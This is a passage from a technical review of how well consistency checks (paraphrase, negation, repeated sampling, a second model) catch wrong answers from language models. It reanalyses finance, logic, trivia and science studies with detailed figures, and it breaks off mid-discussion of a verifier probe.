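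Each statement in that test set has a counterpart with similar wording and the opposite correct answer. Let A be the share of statements that a system judges correctly and B the share of pairs in which it judges both correctly. The share of pairs with exactly one correct answer is 2(A − B), and the share with two wrong answers is 1 − 2A + B. Pairs with two wrong answers pass the consistency check because the answers are opposite. The table applies these formulas to the new system and to three models trained on commonsense questions.

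| System | Error rate before the check | Pairs that pass | Pairs wrong twice | Wrong among passing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 40.6% | 47.8% | 14.5% | 30.3% |
| T5-large | 39.4% | 62.4% | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| UnifiedQA-3B | 28.7% | 60.0% | 8.7% | 14.5% |
| Maieutic prompting | 25.0% | 87.4% | 18.7% | 21.4% |

Maieutic prompting had the lowest error rate before the check, but the check lowered it only from 25.0% to 21.4%, while UnifiedQA's fell by about half, from 28.7% to 14.5%. Passing the check was therefore weaker evidence that an answer from maieutic prompting was correct. A system designed to avoid contradictions leaves fewer for a later check to find, and its remaining errors mostly come in pairs that are consistent with each other.

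Some of these errors may also be disputable. Six language-processing experts reviewed 50 CSQA 2.0 questions that maieutic prompting had answered wrongly. They found that 42% of the explanations the system had accepted for these questions were entirely factual, and Jung and colleagues concluded that many of the questions had no clear-cut answer.

### Reformulated logic problems

The systems above used models that are now several years old. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini. They wrote 350 families of questions, 50 in each of seven categories. Each family has a base question and four reformulations, which may add a negation or a double negation, use the passive voice, or replace "if P then Q" with the equivalent "if not Q then not P". The models could answer "Yes",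 "No" or "Cannot be determined".

Negating a question doesn't always reverse the correct answer. Suppose every dog is a mammal and this animal is a mammal. The correct answer is "no" both to "Is it necessarily a dog?" and to "Can we rule out that it is a dog?" A check that required opposite answers would be unsound, because it would fail a model that answered both questions correctly. Gu and Chen therefore set the expected answer for each negated question separately.

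Gu and Chen call a family consistent only if all five answers are right. The table shows the share of consistent families for GPT-5.4 at its default setting and with "reasoning effort" set to high, which makes the model work through a problem before it answers.

| Category | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic ("if", "and", "or", "not") | 86% | 100% |
| Syllogisms | 94% | 94% |
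| De Morgan's laws (negating "and" and "or") | 100% | 100% |
| Quantifiers ("all", "some") | 92% | 20% |
| Inference in several steps | 100% | 100% |
| Nested negation | 50% | 94% |
| Conditional fallacies | 84% | 98% |

GPT-5.4 got all five answers right in 86.6% of families with both default and high reasoning. High reasoning helped with nested negation, but on quantifiers GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times out of 250 and was wrong all 119 times. GPT-5.4-mini got all five right in 60.3% of families by default and 85.4% with high reasoning. Gu and Chen break down GPT-5.4-mini's results by type of reformulation, not by category. By default, it did worst on "if not Q then not P", answering both the base question and the reformulation correctly in 72.4% of families.

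This score counts consistent errors as inconsistent, so it doesn't show how many families a model answered consistently but wrongly. The other published figures give an upper limit. All five answers in such a family must be wrong, because a right answer would contradict the others. There can therefore be no more of these families than there are wrong answers to base questions.

The limit is tighter for GPT-5.4, which got four base questions wrong, three of them about quantifiers. Its five quantifier errors were spread over four families, so it can't have got all five answers wrong in any of them. At most one family, outside the quantifier category, could therefore be wrong throughout. With high reasoning, GPT-5.4 got 25 base questions wrong, 24 of them about quantifiers. It made 119 quantifier errors, 114 of them on the base question and three kinds of reformulation. Only five were on the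 fourth kind, so at most five quantifier families, and one family elsewhere, could be wrong throughout.

| Model | Wrong base answers | Families all right | Most families that could be consistently wrong | Highest possible error rate among passing families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 4 | 211 | 4 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 14 | 299 | 14 | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 303 | 1 | 0.3% |
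| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 25 | 303 | 6 | 1.9% |

The check rejects many correct answers to catch a few wrong ones. GPT-5.4-mini at its default setting answered 346 of the 350 base questions correctly, and the check would reject 135 of those correct answers. If all four wrong answers passed, the error rate would rise from 1.1% among all answers to 1.9% among those that passed.

These low limits probably don't carry over to questions about obscure facts. Gu and Chen's problems either state the premises or rely on common knowledge, such as that cats are mammals, so a model has little chance to apply a false fact consistently. Most of the errors were in the logic, and reformulating a problem can expose such errors.

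### Negated questions with many right answers

Questions that ask for a name or a place are harder to check by negation. "What is the capital of Spain?" has one right answer, but "What is not the capital of Spain?" has thousands, so a consistency check can only require that the two answers differ. If a model chooses from 20 cities, including Madrid, 380 of the 400 possible pairs of answers pass, but only 19 of those have Madrid as the first answer.

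Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested how often six open models and two commercial ones break this rule. They inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions from six existing datasets about facts, logic and images, and considered only questions that a model had first answered correctly. Depending on the model, 37% to 71% of answers stayed the same when the question was negated. The figure was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5.

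A model that answers "Madrid" to both questions fails the check, but only its second answer is wrong. A filter that rejects the first answer whenever the check fails would therefore reject some right answers, including about half of GPT-5.6 Luna's. A model that answers "Barcelona" to both questions also fails, even though its second answer is right. A model that answers "Barcelona" and then "Madrid" passes, even though both answers are wrong.

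Yoon and colleagues excluded questions that a model first got wrong, so they measured how often right answers pass the check but not how often wrong answers do. For GPT-5.6 Luna, 48% of right answers passed, and about 48% of all answers were wrong before any check. If 30% of its wrong answers passed, about 36% of passing answers would be wrong. If 60% passed, about 53% would be wrong, which is a higher error rate than without the check.

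Yoon and colleagues found that the six open models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it. If models are also more confident when they are right, their right answers will fail this check more often than their wrong ones. They also examined the internal workings of four open models and found that negation weakens retrieval of the original answer and promotes a favoured alternative of the same type. When support for the original answer is strong, this weakening may not be enough to displace it. A model that repeats "Madrid" has then failed to process "not", which is no evidence against Madrid as the capital.

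### Applying several checks to the same questions

Passing negation and implication checks does not show that a model is correct. As counted at the start of this section, 1,023 of the 1,024 consistent patterns for ten unrelated statements contain an error. Yet the survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) says that logically consistent models "can be directly verified for correctness without requiring complicated benchmarks". It also notes that most methods improve only one type of consistency, and that doing so does not necessarily improve the others.

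No published study seems to apply paraphrase, negation and entailment checks to the same questions and report how many answers that pass all three are wrong. Gu and Chen come closest, but they count only the question families in which every answer is right. The finance study by Zhang, Gondara and Novikova also includes negated questions.

Results from separate studies cannot fill this gap, because the effect of combining checks depends on whether they catch the same errors. Suppose each of the three checks passes 60% of wrong answers. The share that passes all three would be 21.6% if the checks catch errors independently, and 60% if the same errors survive every check. The actual share depends on how often a model applies one false fact to every form of the question. Measuring that requires running all three checks on the same answers and marking the answers against a key.

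## Ten kinds of reworded finance questions put to two 2025–2026 models

In October 2026, Zhang and two colleagues at the investment company Vanguard published a study of how consistently GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer finance questions. They changed the same questions in ten ways, including paraphrase and negation, and marked the answers against a key. They report each kind of change separately, so their figures don't show how many wrong answers pass all ten checks. They do report how many right and wrong answers passed and failed, so readers can calculate the error rate among passing answers.

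### The questions, the changes and the score

The researchers drew 200 questions at random from each of four sets. Three are multiple-choice. Two of these resemble Levels 1 and 2 of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exams, and the third resembles an exam for Chartered Market Technicians (CMT), who study price charts and trading volumes. In the fourth set, FinQA, the model must calculate a number from the tables and text of a company's financial report.

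For each kind of change, one language model wrote three variants of a question, and another checked them and approved 98.8%. An invented example is the question "Which of these is a current asset?", with the options inventory, a factory and a patent. Three kinds of change affect only the options: their order, their labels (X, Y and Z instead of A, B and C) or the wording of the wrong ones. Paraphrase rewords the question, and the cross-lingual change translates it into Spanish, French or German. The factual change adds a true and relevant statement, such as that firms expect to sell inventory within a year. The additive change adds something plausible but irrelevant, such as the city where the firm is based. The symmetric change swaps conditions whose order makes no difference, and negation reverses the question so that the right answer changes. The last kind, called self-consistency, keeps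 the question but varies the instructions on how to reason about it.

One question combined with one kind of change makes one observation, which contains four answers: one to the original and one to each variant. The consistency score measures how spread out those answers are:

consistency = 1 − H / log n, where H = −Σ p log p

Here n is the number of answers, and p is the share that give a particular option. If three answers match and one differs, H is 0.56 and log 4 is 1.39, so the score is 0.59. With four answers, only five scores are possible.

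| How the four answers split | Score |
|---|---|
| All four match | 1 |
| Three match, one differs | 0.59 |
| Two of one, two of another | 0.50 |
| Two match, the others both differ | 0.25 |
| All four differ | 0 |

An observation passes if it scores at least 0.80, so all four answers to a multiple-choice question must match. When only three answers are available, the possible scores are 1, 0.42 and 0, so all three must match. Zhang and colleagues call this formula the default for multiple-choice questions and do not say how they scored FinQA's numerical answers.

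### How many wrong answers passed

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the check | 19,579 | 1,213 | 20,792 |
| Fails the check | 1,577 | 801 | 2,378 |
| Total | 21,156 | 2,014 | 23,170 |

Of all 23,170 answers, 2,014 (8.7%) were wrong. Of the 20,792 that passed the consistency check, 1,213 (5.8%) were wrong, an error rate about a third lower. These 1,213 answers were 60% of all wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues also report that 5.24% of all answers were wrong but passed the check.

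Right answers passed 92.5% of the time. Passing therefore multiplied the odds that an answer was wrong by 0.65, from about 1:10.5 to 1:16. Failing was a stronger signal, since 34% of the answers that failed were wrong, four times the base error rate. But the check still rejected about two right answers for every wrong one.

The researchers also write that an error is about 2.03 times more likely to pass than to fail, but their own counts give 1.51.

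The 23,170 observations come from at most 800 questions, so these percentages are less precise than the number of observations suggests. Each question counts about 29 times on average, because the researchers ran it through several kinds of change, on both models, with three pairings of variant-writing and variant-checking models for each. If a model has learned a false rule about bond prices, that one mistake may appear in the table many times. The margin of error on the 8.7% base error rate would be about 0.4 percentage points with 23,170 independent observations and about 2 points with 800. The real margin is somewhere between the two. The study's very small p-values assume independent observations, so they overstate the certainty of its comparisons.

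### Differences between the four question sets

For each set, Zhang and colleagues publish the number of wrong answers, the number of those that passed, and the second number as a share of all answers. Dividing the second number by that share gives the approximate size of each set, and from that the other rates. They don't publish how many right answers passed in each set, so the last column assumes all of them did and is a lower bound.

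| Question set | Wrong answers | Wrong answers that pass | Base error rate | Share of errors that pass | Lowest possible error rate among passing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFA Level 1 | 515 | 248 | 7.9% | 48% | 4.0% |
| CFA Level 2 | 542 | 317 | 8.9% | 58% | 5.4% |
| CMT | 630 | 377 | 9.1% | 60% | 5.6% |
| FinQA | 327 | 271 | 9.0% | 83% | 7.6% |

The models were wrong about equally often on all four sets, but the check caught half of the errors on CFA Level 1 and only a sixth on FinQA. A user who measured the check on the exam questions would greatly overestimate the share of errors it catches on company reports.

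Zhang and colleagues conclude that consistent errors become more common as questions become more complex, because 3.80% of all answers were wrong and passing at CFA Level 1 and 5.22% at Level 2. This is weak evidence because, at the models' error rates, 200 questions contain only 16 to 18 wrong answers per model, too few to tell whether the share of wrong answers that pass is 48% or 58%. Level 2 may also not be harder for strong models. The exam questions came from *FINESSE-Bench* (Stanishevskii, Zmitrovich and colleagues, 2026), which found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.8% on Level 1 and 91.8% on Level 2. Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 also did slightly better on Level 2.

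The gap between the two models also varied by question set. On CFA Level 1, 5.21% of Claude Opus 4.5's answers were wrong but passed the consistency checks, more than twice GPT-5.5's 2.46%. On FinQA, GPT-5.5 had the higher rate, at 8.22% compared with 6.51% for Claude Opus 4.5. The rates were closer on CFA Level 2 (5.99% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.77% for GPT-5.5) and closest on CMT (5.56% and 5.26%).

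### Wrong answers and wrong answer keys

Some of the consistent errors may be right answers to questions whose answer key is wrong. Zhang and colleagues chose finance partly because professionally validated exam questions have unambiguous answers, but the exam questions they used are not official. Stanishevskii and colleagues, who call the questions "CFA-like" and "CMT-like", gathered them from public websites and training materials, checked them by hand for basic correctness, and did not fully document where each came from.

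Slightly older models had lower error rates on official Level 1 questions than the Vanguard study's 7.9%. In *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025) used CFA Institute practice exams for the first two levels. Without a prompt to reason step by step, GPT-5 was wrong on 3.9% of Level 1 questions and 5.7% of Level 2 questions, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 5.4% and 10.2%. Faulty answer keys, harder questions or different prompts could explain part of the Level 1 gap.

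FinQA gives more reason for doubt. Stanishevskii and colleagues tested 53 models on it, and all 53 failed the same 9.33% of the questions. That share was below 2% on each of the exam sets that the Vanguard study used. Questions that every model fails may be very hard, but their answer keys may also be wrong or accept only one of several reasonable readings.

Answer keys are most suspect where several models agree on a different answer. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to judge the keys without seeing any model's answers. Twelve models had all missed 107 questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models chose the same answer. Claude Opus 5.5 found fault with the key on 59 of the 94, and a second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, also rejected it. On 45 of those 59, the reviewer's own answer was the one the models had chosen. A model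 may share the mistakes of the models it is judging, so the researchers released the flagged questions for clinicians to review.

### Stricter thresholds and identical wrong answers

To test whether their result depended on the 0.80 threshold, Zhang and colleagues repeated the calculation for thresholds from 0.50 to 1.00. The share of all answers that were wrong but passed fell from 7.2% to 5.05%, and it changed little from 0.6 upwards. They concluded that consistent errors are a stable feature of the models and that a stricter threshold doesn't remove them.

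For multiple-choice questions, the flat part of the curve comes from the formula and would appear whatever the models answered. No set of four answers can score between 0.59 and 1, so every threshold from 0.6 to 1 passes the same answers.

The sweep effectively compares two rules. The stricter one requires all four answers to match, and 58% of wrong answers pass it. The looser one, at 0.50, also passes answers that split three to one or two to two, and about 83% of wrong answers pass it. Switching to the stricter rule therefore removes about 30% of the wrong answers that passed the looser one. The study doesn't report how many right answers it also removes.

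Four answers are also too few to show whether a wrong answer would persist in a longer test. Zhang and colleagues call the errors deterministic because all the variants got the same wrong answer. But a model with a 90% chance of giving a particular wrong answer each time would give it four times in a row 66% of the time, and fifty times in a row about 0.5% of the time. The study can't distinguish such a model from one that always gives that answer.

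The researchers' main evidence for determinism is that 942 of the 1,213 passing errors (77.7%) had the same wrong answer in every variant. This is hard to reconcile with the threshold sweep. By the researchers' definition, a score of 1 means that all the answers are identical. At a threshold of 1.00, 5.05% of all answers were wrong and passing, which is about 1,170 answers, or 96% of the passing errors.

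The three multiple-choice sets have 248, 317 and 377 passing errors, which add up to exactly 942, and FinQA has the other 271. So it appears that the study counted every passing error on a multiple-choice question as identical, as the formula requires, and none of those on FinQA. One possible reason is that the comparison treated numbers written differently, such as 12% and 0.12, as different answers. If the study did count this way, the 77.7% is the multiple-choice share of the passing errors and does not measure how firmly the models stuck to their wrong answers.

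### Differences between the ten kinds of change

For each kind of rewording, the table gives the share of each model's answers that were wrong but passed the consistency check. The last two columns count these errors for both models together.

| Kind of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.5 | Passing errors | Of which identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 9.48% | 5.28% | 258 | 193 |
| Additive | 7.83% | 9.65% | 67 | 0 |
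| Paraphrase | 6.38% | 5.27% | 165 | 113 |
| Symmetric | 6.27% | 4.41% | 57 | 53 |
| Wording of wrong options | 5.52% | 3.49% | 80 | 80 |
| Order of options | 5.32% | 4.42% | 136 | 136 |
| Self-consistency | 4.98% | 4.86% | 175 | 122 |
| Cross-lingual | 4.31% | 3.98% | 117 | 93 |
| Labels of options | 3.90% | 4.35% | 116 | 116 |
| Negation | 0.24% | 6.26% | 42 | 36 |

The last column fits the explanation above. FinQA questions have no answer options, so the three changes that affect only the options can't apply to them. These are the three kinds of change for which all passing errors are identical. Zhang and colleagues instead argue that agreement is most misleading for superficial changes, because the models most often repeat the same wrong answer after them. But if the non-identical errors all come from FinQA, the pattern shows only which kinds of change included FinQA questions.

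The additive change is the clearest case. The appendix reports that none of its 67 passing errors is identical, but the discussion of the results omits this figure and gives paraphrase's 68.5% as the low end of the range. If the explanation above is right, all 67 come from FinQA, the set with the highest rate of consistent errors, so the additive rates may be high because of the questions rather than the irrelevant text. For Claude Opus 4.5, the factual change has a higher rate than the additive change, although the study's text describes the additive change as highest for both models.

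#### Paraphrase

When answers were checked against paraphrases, 6.38% of Claude Opus 4.5's answers and 5.27% of GPT-5.5's were wrong but passed the check. The error rates among passing answers must be at least this high, because those rates leave out the answers that failed. If 89.7% of answers passed, which is the average pass rate across all kinds of change, the error rates would be 7.1% and 5.9%.

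The two models gave 165 wrong answers that passed the check, of which 113 are identical and 52 probably come from FinQA. Rewording the question left slightly more wrong answers in place (4.98%) than asking it again with different reasoning instructions (4.86%). This comparison is rough because Zhang and colleagues don't publish how many answers were wrong before each check. It doesn't suggest that paraphrases catch more errors than simpler repetition, although earlier studies of weaker models found that rewording exposed many mistakes.

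#### Negation

The models differ most on negation, where almost all of the 42 passing errors came from GPT-5.5. These rates are hard to interpret because a negated question can have several right answers, and Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they compared answers to a question and its negation.

If the scoring simply required the same option each time, a model that accounted for the word "not" would fail the check, and one that ignored it would pass. Claude Opus 4.5's 0.24% might then mean that it nearly always accounted for the negation. If the researchers first converted the answers somehow, the same figure would mean that almost none of its wrong answers passed the check, which would make negation far more effective than any other kind of change for that model. The researchers advise interpreting negation separately, because a model may fail by missing the reversal rather than by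 leaning toward a wrong answer.

#### Comparing the two models

Averaged over the ten kinds of change, the rates are almost the same, 5.42% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.20% for GPT-5.5. This average gives negation, which produced few observations, the same weight as common changes such as paraphrase. Without negation, the averages are 6.0% and 5.1%. In the threshold sweep, which counts every observation equally, 5.54% of Claude Opus 4.5's answers were wrong and passing at a threshold of 1.00, compared with 4.64% of GPT-5.5's.

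The two models were tested on partly different variants. Each had three pairings of a variant-writing model with a variant-checking model, and only two pairings were the same for both. Across all six set-ups, between 4.2% and 6.3% of answers were wrong but passed the consistency check. Changing only the variant-checking model shifted this share by 0.57 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.7 for GPT-5.5, nearly as much as the difference between the two models.

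Zhang and colleagues conclude that a developer cannot fix the problem by excluding one kind of rewording, since consistent errors occur in all of them. A developer could combine the kinds and withhold any answer that fails at least one. The researchers tested the same questions with up to ten kinds of rewording, so their data could show how many wrong answers would still pass, but the published breakdowns don't include that figure.

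### Errors that both models make

Another way to catch a consistent error is to ask a different model. Zhang and colleagues argue that this fails because the two models make the same errors. They calculated that if the models failed independently, both would be wrong on about 45 of the 4,264 observations they had in common. They found 159 on which both models were wrong and passed the check, which they report as 3.54 times the expected number.

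The published ratio of 159 to 45 understates how far the models' errors overlap, because the 45 is the expected number of shared errors of any kind, while the 159 includes only shared errors that passed. The study found 282 shared errors in all, 6.3 times the expected number. If 60% of each model's errors pass, as they do overall, the expected number of shared passing errors is 45 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 16, and 159 is about ten times that.

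However, two models can share more errors than independence would predict without having learned the same false facts, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose that neither model ever errs on the easy half of a set, and each is wrong on 20% of the hard half, independently of the other. Each has an overall error rate of 10%, so independence across the whole set would predict that both are wrong on 1% of questions, but the actual overlap is 2%.

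*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes a more careful comparison. It counts only cases where both models give the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases where at least one is wrong. The level expected by chance depends partly on how often other models' wrong answers to the same question coincide. If a question has one tempting wrong option, it is therefore less surprising when two models both choose it.

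Zhang and colleagues report that the models converged on the same wrong answer to some questions, but their counts of shared errors don't show how often this happened. Kim, Garg and colleagues measured this for many earlier models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On a public leaderboard with 71 models and four options per question, pairs that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had built them.

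Newer models also make many of the same errors. *FinGREAT* (2026) tested models on classifying 483 passages from financial documents. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were equally accurate and made 43 distinct errors between them, 27 of which they shared, so each must have made 35. If their errors were independent, they would share two or three.

Even so, a second model is more useful than Zhang and colleagues suggest. They write that comparing models does not detect shared errors, which is true by definition when both models give the same wrong answer, but the models do not share all their errors. If the two models erred equally often, the expected number of 45 shared errors implies that each was wrong on about 10% of the common observations, or roughly 440. They shared 282 errors, so about a third of each model's errors were on questions the other answered correctly.

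A filter that released an answer only when both models agreed would catch all of those. The error rate would fall from about 10.3% to at most 7.1%, the rate if the models always gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. If they did so 60% of the time, as in the study by Kim and colleagues, it would fall to about 4.4%.

### What a small graded sample can measure

Zhang and colleagues ask evaluators to disclose three figures for each kind of change. Across all their own data, these figures are 5.8%, 60% and 77.7%. They do not publish enough to calculate the first two by kind, because they give the number of wrong answers that passed each kind but not the number that failed.

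They recommend grading a sample of answers, but its size matters more than their advice suggests. At a base error rate of 8.7%, 200 graded questions contain about 17 wrong answers. If 60% of those pass, the margin of error on that share is about 23 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 83%, which covers the whole range of results from CFA Level 1 to FinQA. The error rate among passing answers is easier to measure because it uses all the passing answers. For 200 questions, its margin is about 3.4 points either side of 5.8%. Narrowing the 23-point margin to 10 points would require about 90 wrong answers, or more than 1,000 graded questions at this base error rate.

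## Repeated sampling of trivia and science questions in models of different sizes

The finance study compared only four answers per question, and both its models were strong. Tan and colleagues, who call an error self-consistent only if sixteen answers match, tested nine open models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Five were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and four were versions of Meta's Llama 3.

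### Fifteen more samples for every wrong answer

The questions came from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia, and SciQ, which covers school science. Each of the nine models gave its greedy answer to every question. One of them, Llama 3.1 70B, then compared the answers with the reference answers and marked them correct, incorrect or refused. The researchers dropped the refusals. They checked 300 of the marks by hand and disagreed with one.

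They then drew the fifteen extra samples, but only for the wrong answers. Under their entailment test, "She was born in Paris" and "She was born in France" count as different answers, because the first implies the second but not vice versa. An error counts as inconsistent if even one of the sixteen answers differs. This rule probably undercounts firm errors, because a model that names the same wrong person all sixteen times can fail it by adding a detail once.

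The number of self-consistent errors fell steeply over the first few samples and levelled off after about ten, so more samples at the same temperature would remove few of the remaining errors. Some of these errors look like common misconceptions. One model always answered aluminium instead of magnesium when asked for the lightest widely used structural metal, and Tan and colleagues found blogs that make the same claim. Another model said the moon is new when the earth is between it and the sun, though the moon is full then. Tan and colleagues offer these only as examples, because a firm explanation would require the models' training data.

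### Share of errors that pass, by model size

The published counts for TriviaQA give the share of errors that pass for each model. Here, passing means that all sixteen answers match.

| Model | Wrong answers | Wrong answers that pass | Share of errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24,684 | 1,124 | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26,722 | 2,884 | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22,666 | 4,831 | 21.3% |
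| Llama 3.1 70B | 11,984 | 3,819 | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 33,379 | 2,303 | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34,518 | 6,531 | 18.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 23,312 | 4,837 | 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 23,063 | 5,100 | 22.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 16,620 | 4,824 | 29.0% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that inconsistent errors become rarer as models grow, while self-consistent errors stay level or increase. The TriviaQA counts support this only loosely. Llama's self-consistent errors quadrupled between 1B and 8B but fell by a fifth between 8B and 70B, and Qwen's stayed close to 5,000 from 14B upwards. The share of errors that pass the consistency check, however, rose with each increase in model size in both families.

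The table's count of 6,531 self-consistent errors on TriviaQA for Qwen2.5 7B is doubtful, because the same paper gives 4,638 elsewhere. The lower count would put the model's share at about 14%, and the share would still rise with each step up in model size. The pattern is similar for SciQ, though the paper shows those counts only in a chart.

The larger model's answers are still safer to release, but the check catches a smaller share of its errors. From Llama 8B to 70B, total errors fell by 47%, while errors that passed the check fell by only 21%. So a developer who already uses the check gains less from the larger model than its overall accuracy suggests. If every right answer passed, passing would multiply the odds that an answer is wrong by 0.21 for the 8B model and 0.32 for the 70B model. Lower is better, and both figures are well below the 0.65 in the finance study, where models chose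 among a few options on most questions and only four answers had to match.

Part of the trend may come from faulty answer keys, as in the finance study. Questions with faulty keys don't become rarer as models improve, so they make up a growing share of the errors. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, checked this for 100 TriviaQA questions. Automatic matching marked 14 of DeepSeek Flash's answers wrong. On inspection, four of these were right, and the researchers dropped a fifth question, on the origin of French fries, as disputed. Some of the faults came from the matching, which a language model grader would avoid. Others came from the key, which credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles when he won eight.

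DeepSeek Flash repeated four of its nine remaining errors in all three extra samples, and Claude Sonnet 5 repeated two of its eight. Both models are recent, but these counts are too small to show where the models fall on the trend.

### Whether size is the cause

Faghih and colleagues compared six sizes of Qwen 3, from 0.6B to 32B, and found that larger versions were more accurate and changed their answers less when a question was reworded. This fits the trend but doesn't confirm it, because the stable answers include correct ones.

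Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, drew eight samples per problem at a temperature of 0.6 and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem were identical. The five problem sets covered competition mathematics and difficult multiple-choice questions. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the chance was slightly lower for Qwen3 32B than for Qwen3 8B on all five sets. On MATH-500, it was 30% for the larger model and 38% for the smaller. With reasoning on, it was lower for the larger model on three sets and higher on two.

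Switching reasoning on had a clearer effect than model size. In all ten comparisons, each using one model with the same parameters, wrong answers coincided more often with reasoning on, by a median of 13 percentage points. The result held when Althoubi compared only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. The growing agreement among wrong answers may therefore come from recalling facts, which larger models do better, rather than from size in general. A slip in a calculation can lead to many different numbers, while a trivia question often has one obvious wrong answer.

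Training also affects how often models are confidently wrong. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared base versions of five models, trained only to predict text, with versions tuned to follow instructions. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters and answered 22,267 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and things. A wrong answer counted as high-confidence if the model gave its words an average probability of at least 95%. The tuned versions made 10 to 35 times as many of these errors as their base versions.

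The researchers then drew ten more samples for each high-confidence error, and the tuned models repeated the same false name in 68.4% of cases. At least 7% of all wrong answers across the five tuned models would therefore pass a ten-sample check. The true share is higher because errors below the 95% threshold can also repeat.

Tan and colleagues tested nine models, all of them tuned versions. A company may tune a large model differently from a small one, so the effects of size and tuning are hard to separate in these counts. Huang and colleagues' results on size are mixed. Tuned Qwen3 14B made more high-confidence errors than the 8B version (2,061 compared with 1,768), although it made fewer errors overall. The 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo made 560 high-confidence errors, far fewer than the 1,366 made by Mistral 7B.

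### Detecting errors that repetition misses

To see whether other signals could find these errors, Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each model and subject. Both contained right answers, but one contained only self-consistent errors and the other only inconsistent ones. They tested four kinds of detector:

- Semantic entropy draws ten samples, groups them by meaning and measures how spread out the groups are.
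- Word probability averages the log-probabilities that the model gave to the words of its answer.
- Self-rating shows the model its answer and takes the probability that it replies "true".
- A probe is a small neural network that learns to predict errors from the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across four models and the two subjects.

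| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Word probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Self-rating | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe trained on the other subject | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Probe trained on the same subject | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

Semantic entropy has the widest gap, but much of it follows from how the researchers sorted the errors. If every sample of a wrong answer has the same meaning, its entropy is zero, the lowest possible value. Right answers whose samples also all agree tie with it, and the rest have higher entropy. AUROC counts a tie as half, so if a is the share of right answers with zero entropy, the score is a/2, which is never above 0.5. Two of the eight scores are slightly above 0.5, possibly because the ten samples differed from the fifteen used for sorting.

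This arithmetic gives a rough upper limit on a, which the study doesn't report. Qwen2.5 14B scored 0.44 on TriviaQA, so at most about 89% of its right answers had zero entropy. Since 20.7% of its wrong answers passed the stricter sixteen-answer check, the odds of an error among answers that passed were at least 0.23 times the odds among all its answers.

Word probability is only partly independent of repeated sampling, because a model draws its samples from those same probabilities. An answer that comes up sixteen times in a row must usually have a high probability. Self-rating and the probes are fairer tests because neither depends directly on repetition, but both still do worse on self-consistent errors. Averaged over models and subjects, self-rating's AUROC fell from 0.79 on inconsistent errors to 0.66 on self-consistent ones, and the AUROC of the probe trained on the same subject fell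 from 0.91 to 0.81. Self-consistent errors therefore also look more like right answers inside the model, though the probes can still separate many of them.

Newer models may be better at rating their own answers. When Meyer and colleagues asked for a confidence figure with each answer, the figure separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.96 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.94 for Claude Sonnet 5. Agreement with three extra samples had AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.79. These scores are imprecise because the models made only nine and eight errors, respectively. The scores also combine errors that the models repeated across samples with errors they did not repeat.

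### Borrowing a second model

A probe on a model's own hidden states can't use knowledge that the model lacks. Tan and colleagues reported in their May 2025 preprint that when Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B made the same error just as consistently in only 9.6% of cases. The published version instead compares Qwen2.5 7B with five other models. Depending on the model, they shared 5.4% to 14.2% of its self-consistent errors on TriviaQA and 13.3% to 28.7% on SciQ.

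These figures understate how often two models share an error, because the second model must give the same wrong answer all sixteen times to count. Small models also make few self-consistent errors, which limits how many they can share. Qwen2.5 3B made 2,303 on TriviaQA, so it could have matched at most half of the 4,638 listed for the 7B version.

Even so, the contrast with the finance study is large. If 60% of each model's errors passed the consistency check in that study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared about 60% of their passing errors, counting errors as shared even when the two models gave different wrong answers. Stronger models also make fewer mistakes, so a larger share of those that remain may come from very hard questions or faulty answer keys, which affect both models alike.

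Tan and colleagues used the second model as a verifier. It reads the question and the first model's answer, and a second probe learns to predict errors from the verifier's hidden states. The final score is a weighted average of the two probes:

score = (1 − λ) × own probe + λ × verifier's probe

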